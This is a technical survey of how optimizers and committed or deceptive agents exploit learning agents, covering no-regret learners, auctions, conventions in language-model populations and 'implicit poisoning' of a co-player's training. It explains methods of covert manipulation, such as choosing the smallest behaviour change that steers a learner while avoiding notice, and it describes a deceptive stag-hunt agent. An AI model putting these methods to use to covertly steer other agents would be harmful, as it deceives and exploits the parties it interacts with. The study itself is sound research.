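A mean-based learner nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. More exactly, over T rounds, if an action's total is more than γT behind another's, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Many standard no-regret methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its past payoff.

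The standard for judging the optimizer's payoff is the Stackelberg value, the most it can get per round if it commits to one fixed mix of actions and the learner plays a best response. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. It only has to play the right mix long enough for the learner to adjust. They then asked whether the optimizer could get more by changing its play over time.

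### A game in two halves

Against mean-based learners it sometimes can. Deng and colleagues proved this with the following game, in which the optimizer chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, √γ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

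The optimizer can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, √γ is 0.1, and the learner plays the action with the best running total, starting with Left.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | Running totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
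| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The optimizer earns 900, or 0.9 per round, which approaches 1 as √γ shrinks. The learner earns nothing overall. Its regret is also zero, because it would have earned nothing by always playing Mid or always playing Right. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have gained 1 in each of the last 450 rounds by playing Mid instead of Right.

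The learner avoided Mid because Mid's running total still included the 500 points it would have lost in the first half. A new learner that joined in round 501 would have switched to Mid as soon as it saw Bottom, and would have earned 1 in almost every round. Compared with that new learner, the original learner lost nearly 500 points because of its experience with the optimizer. But if the optimizer had played its best fixed mix, the learner would have earned only between 0 and 100 points over the whole game, depending on which of several equally good mixes the optimizer chose. Compared with that outcome, the optimizer gained 900 points and the learner lost at most 100.

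### What a stricter rule prevents

This plan fails if the learner has no swap regret. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) explains that such a learner keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches from Left to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid immediately looks better than Right. It soon moves to Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 per round.

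Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer playing against a no-swap-regret learner cannot average more than the Stackelberg value per round, except by an amount that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play, or the learner would have swap regret. The optimizer therefore averages at most about the Stackelberg value in every group, and so in the whole game.

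Ordinary no-regret learning is enough when the learner has only two actions, A and B. The only possible swaps are then to play A throughout, to play B throughout, or to exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so it is small when both of those are small.

M-FOS exploited its learner in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the game has only two actions. The theorem does not apply because that learner had high regret. It cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and each time it would have scored 1 more by defecting against the same move, so its regret was about 0.95 per round. A no-regret learner would have ended up defecting almost always and could not have averaged much below −2.

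The stricter guarantee, low swap regret, takes more rounds to achieve. The usual method runs a separate no-regret learner for each action and combines their recommendations. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bounds Hartline gives guarantee regret below 0.1 per round after about 920 rounds, but swap regret below 0.1 per round only after about 9,200.

Even a little remaining swap regret can raise the optimizer's payoff a lot. In one of Hartline's examples, the optimizer can get 1 if the learner plays Left and nothing if it plays Right, while the learner gains a tiny amount ε by playing Right. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, but it can average one half while the learner loses only ε/2 per round, which is also the learner's swap regret per round.

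The protection can also hurt the learner when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) paired learning algorithms in several classes of games and found that when a player switched from a no-regret to a no-swap-regret algorithm, its own payoff usually fell. Slow learning may be part of the reason, because raising the no-swap-regret algorithm's learning rate gave promising results.

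These theorems cover games in which each player makes one choice per round. Hartline notes that games with several moves or private information require stronger conditions than no swap regret, and Overcooked and Hanabi have both features in some form. According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), minimising full swap regret is also computationally intractable in the general online setting, although efficient methods exist for a variant called profile swap regret.

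### Why "no regret" does not mean "unharmed"

Swap regret has the same basic weakness as regret, because it holds the other player's moves fixed, even those the learner provoked. For example, a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat in a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma scores 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −1,998. Its regret is zero, because cooperating against those same moves would have scored less. But if the learner had always cooperated, it would have scored −1,000.

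Arora and colleagues instead proposed policy regret, which accounts for the other player's reaction, so for this learner it is 998. Minimizing regret can therefore require the opposite behaviour from minimizing policy regret. Always cooperating with tit-for-tat gives zero policy regret but a regret of about 1 per round.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every possible opponent, because an opponent might punish its first move forever. But if the opponent remembers only the last m moves, Arora and colleagues showed that a learner can guarantee low policy regret by holding each choice for a batch of more than m rounds and learning only from the batch's average payoff. In batches of ten rounds with tit-for-tat, cooperation averages −1 or −1.2, depending on the previous batch, and defection averages −1.8 or −2. A no-regret rule applied to the batches therefore learns to cooperate.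 Learning is slower, however, because ten rounds provide only one observation.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that with some opponents, any sequence of play that keeps one of the two measures low makes the other high. The conflict disappears when both players use no-regret rules that respond only gradually to recent moves, as multiplicative weights does. Tit-for-tat is not gradual, since a single move reverses its behaviour. However, the paper's version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m moves, so it would not detect influence that builds up over a longer period.

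*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the idea to Markov games. The opponent chooses its policy for each episode in response to the learner's last m policies. The learner is compared with the best fixed policy, evaluated once the opponent has settled into its response to that policy.

A learner can have low policy regret and still be harmed. In the L and R game, the learner paired with A ended up making the best possible choices, yet earned half as much per round as the learner paired with B.

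### A seller who knows how buyers learn

In auctions, a learner can earn much less than it would even with a profit-maximising partner that doesn't manipulate it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) studies a seller who offers an item every round to a buyer whose value for it varies at random. Suppose the value is 2 or 3 with equal probability. The seller's best fixed price is 2, because at 3 the seller would sell only half the time and average 1.5 per round. At a price of 2, the buyer always buys and keeps 0.5 per round on average.

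Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can collect nearly the full average value of 2.5 per round by changing the terms of the auction over time. A bid first brings the buyer good results, which raise that bid's running total. The terms then become bad, but the buyer keeps making the bid until the total is used up. The proof arranges these periods so that the buyer buys in every round, however much it values the item, and ends with almost zero. As in the game with two halves, the buyer has little regret, because never bidding would also have left it with zero.

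*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this to auctions with several mean-based buyers. The seller does not need to know which mean-based rule they use. But Deng and colleagues note that a single buyer can protect itself with a different no-regret rule, one that limits the seller to the revenue of the best one-round auction.

### When it pays to be manipulable

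Resisting manipulation can leave a learner worse off, as a small change to the two-half game shows. Suppose the optimizer gets 0.1 instead of 0 when it plays Top and the learner plays Left, and the learner gets a bonus of 1 whenever the optimizer plays Bottom. The bonus doesn't affect the learner's choices, because it raises all three running totals equally. If the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, it earns 950 and a mean-based learner earns 500. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer's best plan is to play Top throughout, and each earns about 100.

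*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites more realistic cases from work by Guruganesh and colleagues on contracts, in which one party pays another for results. In some of these settings, both parties do better if the learner uses a manipulable rule.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore asked which learning rules are Pareto-optimal, rather than which single rule is best. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well against every possible optimizer and clearly better against at least one. Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, but several standard mean-based rules, including multiplicative weights, are not in some games. Infinitely many other rules are also Pareto-optimal, and the rule that beats a mean-based one is often not a no-swap-regret rule. The theory thus gives a good reason to avoid the standard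 rules in those games, but a weaker reason to choose a no-swap-regret rule.

A learner with some idea of what the optimizer wants can choose its learning rule more precisely. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes that the learner knows the optimizer's possible payoffs and how likely each is, and gives an efficient way to find the no-regret rule with the highest expected payoff for the learner. In effect, a learner using this rule offers each type of optimizer a pattern of joint play, and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the optimizer departs from it. The learner can then accept patterns that benefit both sides and still limit what the optimizer could gain by manipulation.

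### How hard it is to find the best plan

In zero-sum games, the optimizer gains exactly what the learner loses, and that amount is small. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) bounds how far an optimizer can exceed the value of the game, the payoff each side can secure with perfect play. Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a step size of 0.01. Over 10,000 rounds, the optimizer's advantage is then at most about 160 points, or 0.016 per round. The paper also gives the first evidence that planning is hard for the optimizer in other games, but only against a learner that always plays the action with the best running total, and only for finding a plan very close to the best.

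Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved a much stronger result for multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always find a plan whose total is close to the best possible. The shortfall can be a constant amount per round, so it doesn't shrink in longer games. They proved this by constructing games in which a near-optimal plan would also solve a version of the travelling-salesman problem.

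In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extended this result to every mean-based rule for which γ shrinks fast enough. The problem remains hard even if the optimizer can randomise in every round and is designed for one particular rule. The paper also showed that the problem is easy in zero-sum games. The optimizer only needs to play a best response to the learner's current mix in each round, and its total payoff falls short of the best possible by no more than the bound on the learner's regret.

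These results give learners little protection. They rule out a method that works well in every game, and the number of actions in the games used in the proofs grows with T. A particular game may be easy, and even in a hard one the optimizer may find a profitable plan without finding the best one. The plan "Top, then Bottom" took no computation. Efficient plans also exist for some auctions and contracts, and for games where each player has two actions, according to Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman. Because the theorems concern only the optimizer's reward, they don't limit how much a learner can lose to a partner that plans badly or acts carelessly.

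### One optimizer and several learners

With more than one learner, even the optimizer's basic guarantee fails. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners can match their choices in two ways, and each learner earns 1 from either match. The optimizer earns 1 from one match and 0 from the other. The learners can settle on the match that gives the optimizer 0, and they stay there because neither has any regret.

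The learners' protection weakens too. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers in an online marketplace whose owner tries to profit from how the sellers' pricing algorithms learn. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. Collina and colleagues designed learning rules that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but the rules have to compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which is believed to be intractable in general. They also proved that any set of no-regret rules with the same guarantee would face this difficulty.

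Learning rules designed for the common good are especially vulnerable. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, October 2026) studies a rule that leads a group to the outcome with the highest total payoff, although each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. A player that sees its payoff change usually starts choosing at random. The higher its new payoff, the more likely it is to settle again, so the group eventually spends most of its time at outcomes with a high total payoff.

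Shah and Marden then let one player deviate from the learning rule. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its partner gets 0. If both players follow the rule, they settle on cooperation. If one always cooperates instead, the player still following the rule learns to defect, and the cooperator gets 0. If one plays at random, the player following the rule never settles.

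A selfish deviant can do this deliberately by changing one parameter of the rule so that its own payoff counts double. The weighted total is then 1.5 for mutual cooperation (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) and 1.6 when the deviant defects alone (0 + 2 × 0.8). The players settle on the deviant defecting alone, and the partner gets 0, although it could have guaranteed itself 0.2 by always defecting.

No other rule of this type avoids the problem. Suppose the deviant follows the group's rule but enters false payoffs into it, such as 0.02 instead of 0.5 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 instead of 0.8 for exploiting the partner. The apparent totals are then 0.52 and 0.9, so any rule that finds the highest total will choose exploitation. The other players cannot detect this because they see only their own payoffs. The results describe where play settles in the long run as random experiments become rare, so they don't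 show how quickly a deviant would profit. Shah and Marden suggest that a robust rule may require players to communicate or coordinate.

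## How can learners be steered into a worse convention?

A learner can lose even when nobody gains, because players in a game with more than one equilibrium may settle in one that is worse for all of them. Which equilibrium they reach depends partly on whom they meet while learning, so a few agents that never adapt can decide the outcome for a whole population.

### Two equilibria in the stag hunt

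In one version of the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 4 if its partner does too, and nothing otherwise. A player who hunts hare always gets 3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Both players are better off when both hunt stag, so this is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Both hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a game like this means that hare is the better choice when a partner is equally likely to hunt either: it yields 3 on average, while stag yields 2.

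Now suppose that a large population plays in random pairs, and a share x of it hunts stag:

average return from stag = 4x

average return from hare = 3

Stag is worth choosing only when x is above 3/4. Learners that start above this share all end up hunting stag, and those that start below it all end up hunting hare. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, so hare's basin is three times as wide as stag's.

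Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, encountered this problem in a stag hunt on a small grid. Two agents trained together did not learn to hunt stag in any training run. Early in training, neither agent hunts stag well, so each earns very little by trying.

A population can stay in the worse equilibrium indefinitely, since nobody gains by being the only one to switch. The economist Brian Arthur described a similar "lock-in" for technologies. He showed that a widely adopted but inferior product can be more useful to its next buyer than a better rival, as Hila (2026) recounts in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*.

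### What a tenth of the population can do

A population starts with 80% stag hunters. If agents that always take hare replace a tenth of the stag hunters and a tenth of the rest, the share of stag hunters falls to 72%, just below the threshold.

| | Share hunting stag | Return from stag | Original members' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the replacement** | 80% | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| **After it, with frozen members** | 72% | 2.88 | 2.90 |
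| **After it, once members have learned** | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| **No replacement, once members have learned** | 100% | 4 | 4 |

A test with frozen members stops at the second row and shows a loss of 0.26. If the members learn, a stag hunter can gain 0.12 by switching to hare. Each switch lowers the return of the remaining stag hunters, which gives the next one more reason to switch. The learners' average falls to about 2.38 before it recovers to 3. Without the newcomers they would have reached 4, so they end up losing 1 per round, about four times the loss in the frozen test. An evaluator who compared only the second and third rows would see an improvement.

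The newcomers don't benefit either. They get 3 per round, but would have got 3.28 by hunting stag in the frozen population. If they leave after the others have learned, the worse convention persists, because a lone stag hunter still gets nothing.

The share of newcomers needed to shift a population depends on how close it is to the threshold. If 80% of the population hunts stag, slightly more than 6% is enough to shift it to hare. If everyone hunts stag, it takes more than 25%. Shifting an all-hare population to stag takes more than 75%.

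How easily learners can be steered also depends on the rules of the game. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten language-model agents play a stag hunt in which hare pays 12 and stag pays 20, but only if all ten hunt stag. Stag is worth choosing only if each of the other nine is at least 94% likely to hunt it, and one agent that always takes hare makes it worthless. In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) found that committed agents can tip a population in coordination games. In other types of game, whether they could do so depended on how the players learn and who meets whom.

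### When the two sides prefer different conventions

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Suppose the focal agent gets 3 and its partner gets 2 if both choose Bach, the payoffs are reversed if both choose Stravinsky, and each gets nothing if they choose differently. Both outcomes where they match are equilibria, and neither is better for everyone.

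The focal agent can establish the convention it prefers by always choosing Bach. Let q be the partner's probability of choosing Bach. The partner's return is then 2q, so a gradient learner with a step size of 0.1 raises q by 0.2 after every episode. Even if q starts at 0, the learner always chooses Bach from the sixth episode on. The focal agent earns less at first than it would by always choosing Stravinsky, but by the tenth episode its total is 21 rather than 20. Once the learner always chooses Bach, it gets 2 per episode, instead of 3 with a focal agent that always chooses Stravinsky or 2.5 with one that takes turns.

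Always choosing Bach takes less skill than extortion, since the focal agent doesn't have to respond to anything the learner does. Even a learner that meets the stricter standard of no swap regret comes to choose Bach, because Bach is the best response to an agent that always chooses it.

A test with frozen partners could easily favour agents that adapt over stubborn ones. The stubborn agent scores zero and looks incompetent when its partner always chooses Stravinsky. It scores 3 with a partner that always chooses Bach, but so does any agent that adapts.

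### When either convention would do

Some conventions are arbitrary, such as which side of the road to drive on. Once everyone has switched, they are as well off as before, so they lose only during the switch. Suppose that two players get 1 each if they match and nothing otherwise, and that a learner used to one convention meets an agent that always follows the other. With a step size of 0.1, the learner needs ten updates to switch and loses 5.5 in total. If it later returns to its old partners, it loses the same amount again. A frozen partner would lose 1 in every episode for as long as the two were paired, so here the frozen test exaggerates the long-run harm.

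Older work on conventions mostly studied the newcomer's side of this problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten agents to drive around a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent did badly when it was moved into a group with the other convention. In a language task with 20 symbols for three landmarks, a pair could learn any of at least 6,840 incompatible codes.

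The proposed remedies make the newcomer adapt. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a little imitation to the agent's training, and 20 observed moves were enough for it to learn which side the group drove on. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) used separate parts of a network for a task's rules and a partner's conventions, so that an agent can keep what it knows about the rules when it gets a new partner.

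If the newcomer doesn't adapt, the group may not either. In an example from Lerer and Peysakhovich, five agents choose A or B, and each earns 1 for every other agent with the same choice. If one of them can only choose A, the other four may well keep choosing B. Each of the four then earns 3 instead of the 4 it would earn if they all switched to A, but an agent that switched alone would earn only 1.

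### Committed minorities among language models

Since 2024, researchers have studied how groups of language-model agents form conventions and how a committed minority, which always makes the same choice, can overturn them. In these experiments, the agents' weights stay fixed, and the agents adapt to a record of recent interactions or to the others' current choices.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play the naming game. In each step, two of 24 agents meet at random and each picks a name from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider population. With each of the four models, the population nevertheless settled on a single name, within 15 rounds for three of them. In early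 rounds, agents running one of the models almost always repeated their name after a match and switched to their partner's after a mismatch.

The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one of two names and added agents that always used the other. The whole population switched if the share of these committed agents was above a certain threshold. Otherwise the two names coexisted, because the committed agents never gave up theirs. This threshold was 2% in one case and 67% in another, depending on the model and which name the population already used. Since all names earn the same points, the harm comes from failed matches, each of which leaves an agent 150 points worse off than a successful one. Flint Ashery and colleagues left games with unequal payoffs to future work.

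This was modeled on a 2018 experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues ran with people. Centola's team let ten groups settle on a name and then added bots that made up 15% to 35% of each group, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024).

Two studies measured the threshold more broadly. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open-weight models in groups of 24, with minorities of 10% to 40%. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents with choice probabilities taken from four language models. Each agent met only its neighbours in a network. In the most uneven network, a few hubs had far more neighbours than the rest.

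| Population | Committed share needed to overturn a convention |
|---|---|
| **People** (Centola and colleagues) | 21–25% |
| **Four language models** (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | From 2% to 67% |
| **Nine small models that formed a convention** (Bin Tareaf) | 20% for two models, 30% or 40% for five, more than 40% for two |
| **Simulated agents in an uneven network** (Passaro and colleagues) | Median of 3% at the hubs, 16% at random positions, 35% at the least connected positions |

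The thresholds vary so much that no single figure is safe to assume for a new system. For three of the four models, networked populations were usually easier to tip than those in which any two agents can meet, so a test with random pairing may make a convention look more robust than it is. Group size also matters. In the simulations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), chance often decided which of two words a small group adopted, while a large group that reached agreement always adopted the same one. Sometimes this was the word the agents had individually been less likely to choose.

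It is less clear how much the agents learn from each other in such games. The language models' training data may include descriptions of the original experiments, and copies of one model may prefer the same name. In Bin Tareaf's tests, five models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the names in a different order, they still agreed on one name but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. He concludes that the agents do negotiate, but that a shared preference for certain names explains much of their agreement.

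A population may also stay tipped after the minority has left. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed each of 50 agents the others' current opinions and asked which of two it supported. They found that most models fit one formula:

chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias. A group can get stuck on the side it is biased against only if β is above 1 and the bias is small. At β = 2, the bias must be below about 0.27.

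On a question about gender classification, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents and later removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. On a question about energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so only the new majority kept the opinion in place. These opinions carried no payoffs, so the experiment shows lock-in but not a loss to the agents.

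### Stag hunts with an unreliable member

Experiments with payoffs show why a collapse in cooperation is not necessarily harm through learning. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) had four language models play a stag hunt for five rounds. Each got 10 if all four hunted stag. If anyone hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 and the stag hunters got nothing. Every agent announced a word before each round. In some games, one agent always announced "stag" and then hunted hare.

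The other agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. They earned an average of 1.5 per round, compared with 8.0 in games without the deceiver. But the hunt could never succeed with the deceiver present, so an agent that learned to take hare was protecting itself. Models that mostly switched to hare for good earned 2.42 per round, compared with 0.45 for models that kept trying to cooperate. Learning would have harmed the agents if they had kept taking hare after an honest partner replaced the deceiver, but the experiment did not test this.

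*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects more directly. At least three of its five agents had to hunt stag for the hunt to succeed, and the simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices. The success rate fell from 97% with one agent reversed to 12% with four, but with four reversed, the agents' original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time. Most of the fall therefore came from the reversal itself, and a smaller part from agents losing confidence in the others.

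### Steering towards a better convention

The same influence can help learners. Suppose 70% of a population hunts stag, which is too few to sustain stag hunting, so its members are drifting towards hare. Replacing a fifth of them, drawn proportionally from stag and hare hunters, with agents that always hunt stag raises the share to 76%, enough to reverse the drift. In a test that freezes the original members' strategies, they gain only 0.17 per round on average, but if they can learn, they end up with 4 per round instead of 3.

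Examples of good play can have a similar effect during training. When Lerer and Peysakhovich gave an agent enough recorded moves by stag hunters, it often learned to hunt stag, and did better than agents trained together without such examples.

An outsider can also steer learners by paying them. Suppose it promises 3.1 to any stag hunter whose partner takes hare. Hunting stag now earns at least 3.1 whatever the partner does, so learners switch to stag. Once they all hunt stag, the outsider pays nothing. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) proved the much more general result that payments shrinking towards zero can lead no-regret learners to the best equilibrium, even if the payer sees only the moves players actually make.

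The payer in this example has to know the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies a payer that doesn't know them at first and learns what the players want from how they respond to payments and signals. But an agent that can influence others only through its own moves cannot, in general, learn their payoffs without knowing details of how they learn.

Payments can also lead learners to the worse equilibrium. If the outsider instead promises an extra 1.1 to any hare hunter whose partner hunts stag, a hare hunter gets 4.1 against a stag hunter and 3 against another hare hunter. Hunting hare is then always the better choice, even when everyone else hunts stag. The learners all switch to hare, the payments stop, and each learner gets 3 instead of 4.

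## Can a co-player's training be manipulated through ordinary play?

Yes, in some games. An agent that controls nothing but its own moves can lead a learner to adopt a policy that somebody else chose in advance. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this implicit poisoning. In machine learning, poisoning usually means corrupting what a learner trains on, for example by falsifying its rewards. Implicit poisoning leaves the rewards and the rules of the game alone. The focal agent plays differently while the learner trains, and the learner's best response to this new behaviour is the target policy. (Gleave and colleagues' adversarial opponents, by contrast, exploited agents whose training was over.)

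### The matching game

In a small example from the paper, the focal agent plays *a* or *b*, and the learner can play *a*, play *b*, or abstain. The learner earns 1 if its action matches the focal agent's, 0 if it doesn't, and a fixed amount r, between 0 and 1, if it abstains. Normally the focal agent always plays *a*, so the learner learns to do the same and earns 1 per round.

Suppose r is 0.6 and the focal agent starts choosing between *a* and *b* at random with equal probability. The learner now averages 0.5 from *a* or *b* and 0.6 from abstaining, so it learns to abstain. Later the focal agent goes back to always playing *a*. The table shows what a co-player earns per round at each stage.

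| Focal agent's behaviour | Frozen co-player that always plays *a* | Learning co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Always plays *a*** | 1 | 1 |
| **Mixes evenly** | 0.5 | 0.6, once it has learned to abstain |
| **Always plays *a* again** | 1 | 0.6, until it relearns |

During the mixing, a co-player that learns loses 0.4 per round, compared with 0.5 for a frozen one. Afterwards the frozen co-player recovers at once, while the learner keeps abstaining and still loses 0.4 per round. Learning causes all of this later loss, since a co-player that still played *a* would earn 1. A test with a frozen co-player therefore overstates the learner's loss per round during the mixing and misses its loss afterwards.

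The focal agent doesn't have to mix evenly. If it plays *a* with probability x, the learner averages x from playing *a* and 1 − x from playing *b*, and it will abstain only if r is higher than both. With r at 0.6, any x between 0.4 and 0.6 works. One of the two averages is always at least 0.5, so if r is below 0.5, the focal agent cannot make abstaining the best choice. Someone who could alter the learner's rewards could get around this limit by raising r above 1, and the learner would then abstain even if the focal agent always played *a*.

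### Finding the smallest change

Mohammadi and colleagues assume that whoever controls the focal agent wants to avoid notice, so its behaviour should differ as little as possible from normal. As before, let θ be the focal agent's policy, φ the learner's policy and R(θ, φ) the learner's return. Write θ₀ for the focal agent's normal policy and φ† for the target. The problem is then to choose θ so as to

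minimise Cost(θ, θ₀)

subject to R(θ, φ†) ≥ R(θ, φ) + ε for every other policy φ

Here "other" means that φ differs from the target in at least one state the players would reach under the target policy. The margin ε allows for an imperfect learner, which may learn any policy within ε of the best.

The cost measures how far the focal agent departs from its normal behaviour. For each state s, let d(s) be the sum, over the focal agent's actions, of the absolute changes in their probabilities. Then

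Cost = (Σₛ d(s)ᵖ)^(1/p)

where p is at least 1. With p = 1, this adds up the changes in all states, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest ones. (The paper's definition has the two exponents the other way round, but its bounds use this form.)

In the matching game, mixing evenly lowers the probability of *a* by 0.5 and raises that of *b* by 0.5, a total change of 1. With a margin of 0.05, the smallest change that works is to play *a* 55% of the time, a total change of 0.9. If r were 0.9, playing *a* 85% of the time would be enough, a total change of 0.3. The required change is smaller when the learner loses less by adopting the target.

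The problem has no term for the focal agent's own return, whereas M-FOS manipulates learners to earn more. The focal agent also follows one fixed policy throughout the learner's training, so stricter learning rules do not protect the learner here, just as they did not protect against the agent that always chose Bach.

### When the target is out of reach

An agent can influence a learner's rewards only as far as its own actions affect them. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that if the focal agent changes its behaviour by at most d in any state, the learner's expected immediate reward for any action changes by at most d times the largest reward in the game. Many target policies are therefore impossible to induce this way, whereas attacks that can change rewards without limit can always force the target policy.

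Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given target is possible is NP-hard, by showing that a general method for deciding it would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The problem is hard because the focal agent's policy affects both the reward the learner gets in each state and how often the learner reaches that state. If the focal agent doesn't affect which state comes next, and play reaches every state, the problem becomes easy to solve. Like the hardness results for optimizers, this one concerns the worst case.

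The paper also gives a lower bound on the cost of any solution:

Cost ≥ (1 − γ)/2 × gap ÷ (largest reward + γ × largest value)

The gap is roughly the most the learner could gain by departing from the target in a single state while the focal agent behaves normally. The largest value is the highest return from any state if the learner follows the target. In the matching game with r = 0.6, the gap is 0.4, and γ is 0 because each round stands alone. This gives a lower bound of 0.2. The paper's upper bound, which applies in the easy case, is 1.6. The true minimum without a margin is 0.8, so both bounds are correct but loose.

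### Experiments in four environments

Mohammadi and colleagues tested implicit poisoning in four simulated environments.

| Environment | Focal agent's normal behaviour | Target policy for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Navigation**, with nine locations | Always chooses "left" | Always choose "right" |
| **Inventory**, in which the learner stocks a warehouse and the focal agent sets demand | Demands 0 to 9 items, all equally likely | Restock to 7 items |
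| **1D Push**, on a line | Goes to a goal and stays there | Stop slightly short of the goal |
| **2D Push**, on a plane | Goes to a goal and stays there | Stop about 3 units from the goal |

In Navigation, the learner gets 5 points when its choice matches the focal agent's and loses 5 when it doesn't. The focal agent can teach it to go right by always going right, but this changes the focal agent's behaviour as much as possible in every location. The researchers instead searched in small steps for policies that change the behaviour less. In both Navigation and Inventory, the search found policies that required much smaller changes than such simple ones. It also did better than versions that ignored the size of the change or took large steps.

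The cost rose when the researchers required a larger margin, and when the new policy controlled only some of the focal agent's moves and the normal policy controlled the rest. If the new policy controls too few moves, there may be no solution. In the matching game with r at 0.6, for example, it must control at least 40% of the moves, since otherwise the focal agent still plays *a* more than 60% of the time.

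The Push environments required neural networks. The researchers trained five focal policies at each setting and then trained five new learners with each. When the training put enough weight on success, the learners came closer to the target than they did with simple hand-written focal policies. In 2D Push, their average distance from the goal was almost the same as under the target policy. The learner in 2D Push lost points for being near the focal agent, and with a larger penalty, the focal agent had to change less to steer it. These experiments measured how closely learners followed the target and how much the focal agent had to change, but not how long the learners kept the new policy after the focal agent returned to normal.

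### How long the effect lasts

In the matching game, this depends heavily on the learning rule. A learner that follows the exact gradient recovers quickly. Suppose it only ever abstains or plays *a*, and let x now be its own probability of playing *a*. Once the focal agent always plays *a* again, the learner's return is 0.6 + 0.4x, so with a step size of 0.1, x rises by 0.04 per episode. After 25 updates the learner always plays *a* again, having lost 5.2 in total.

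A Q-learner can take much longer because it learns only from the actions it tries. After each round, it updates its estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (payoff − old estimate)

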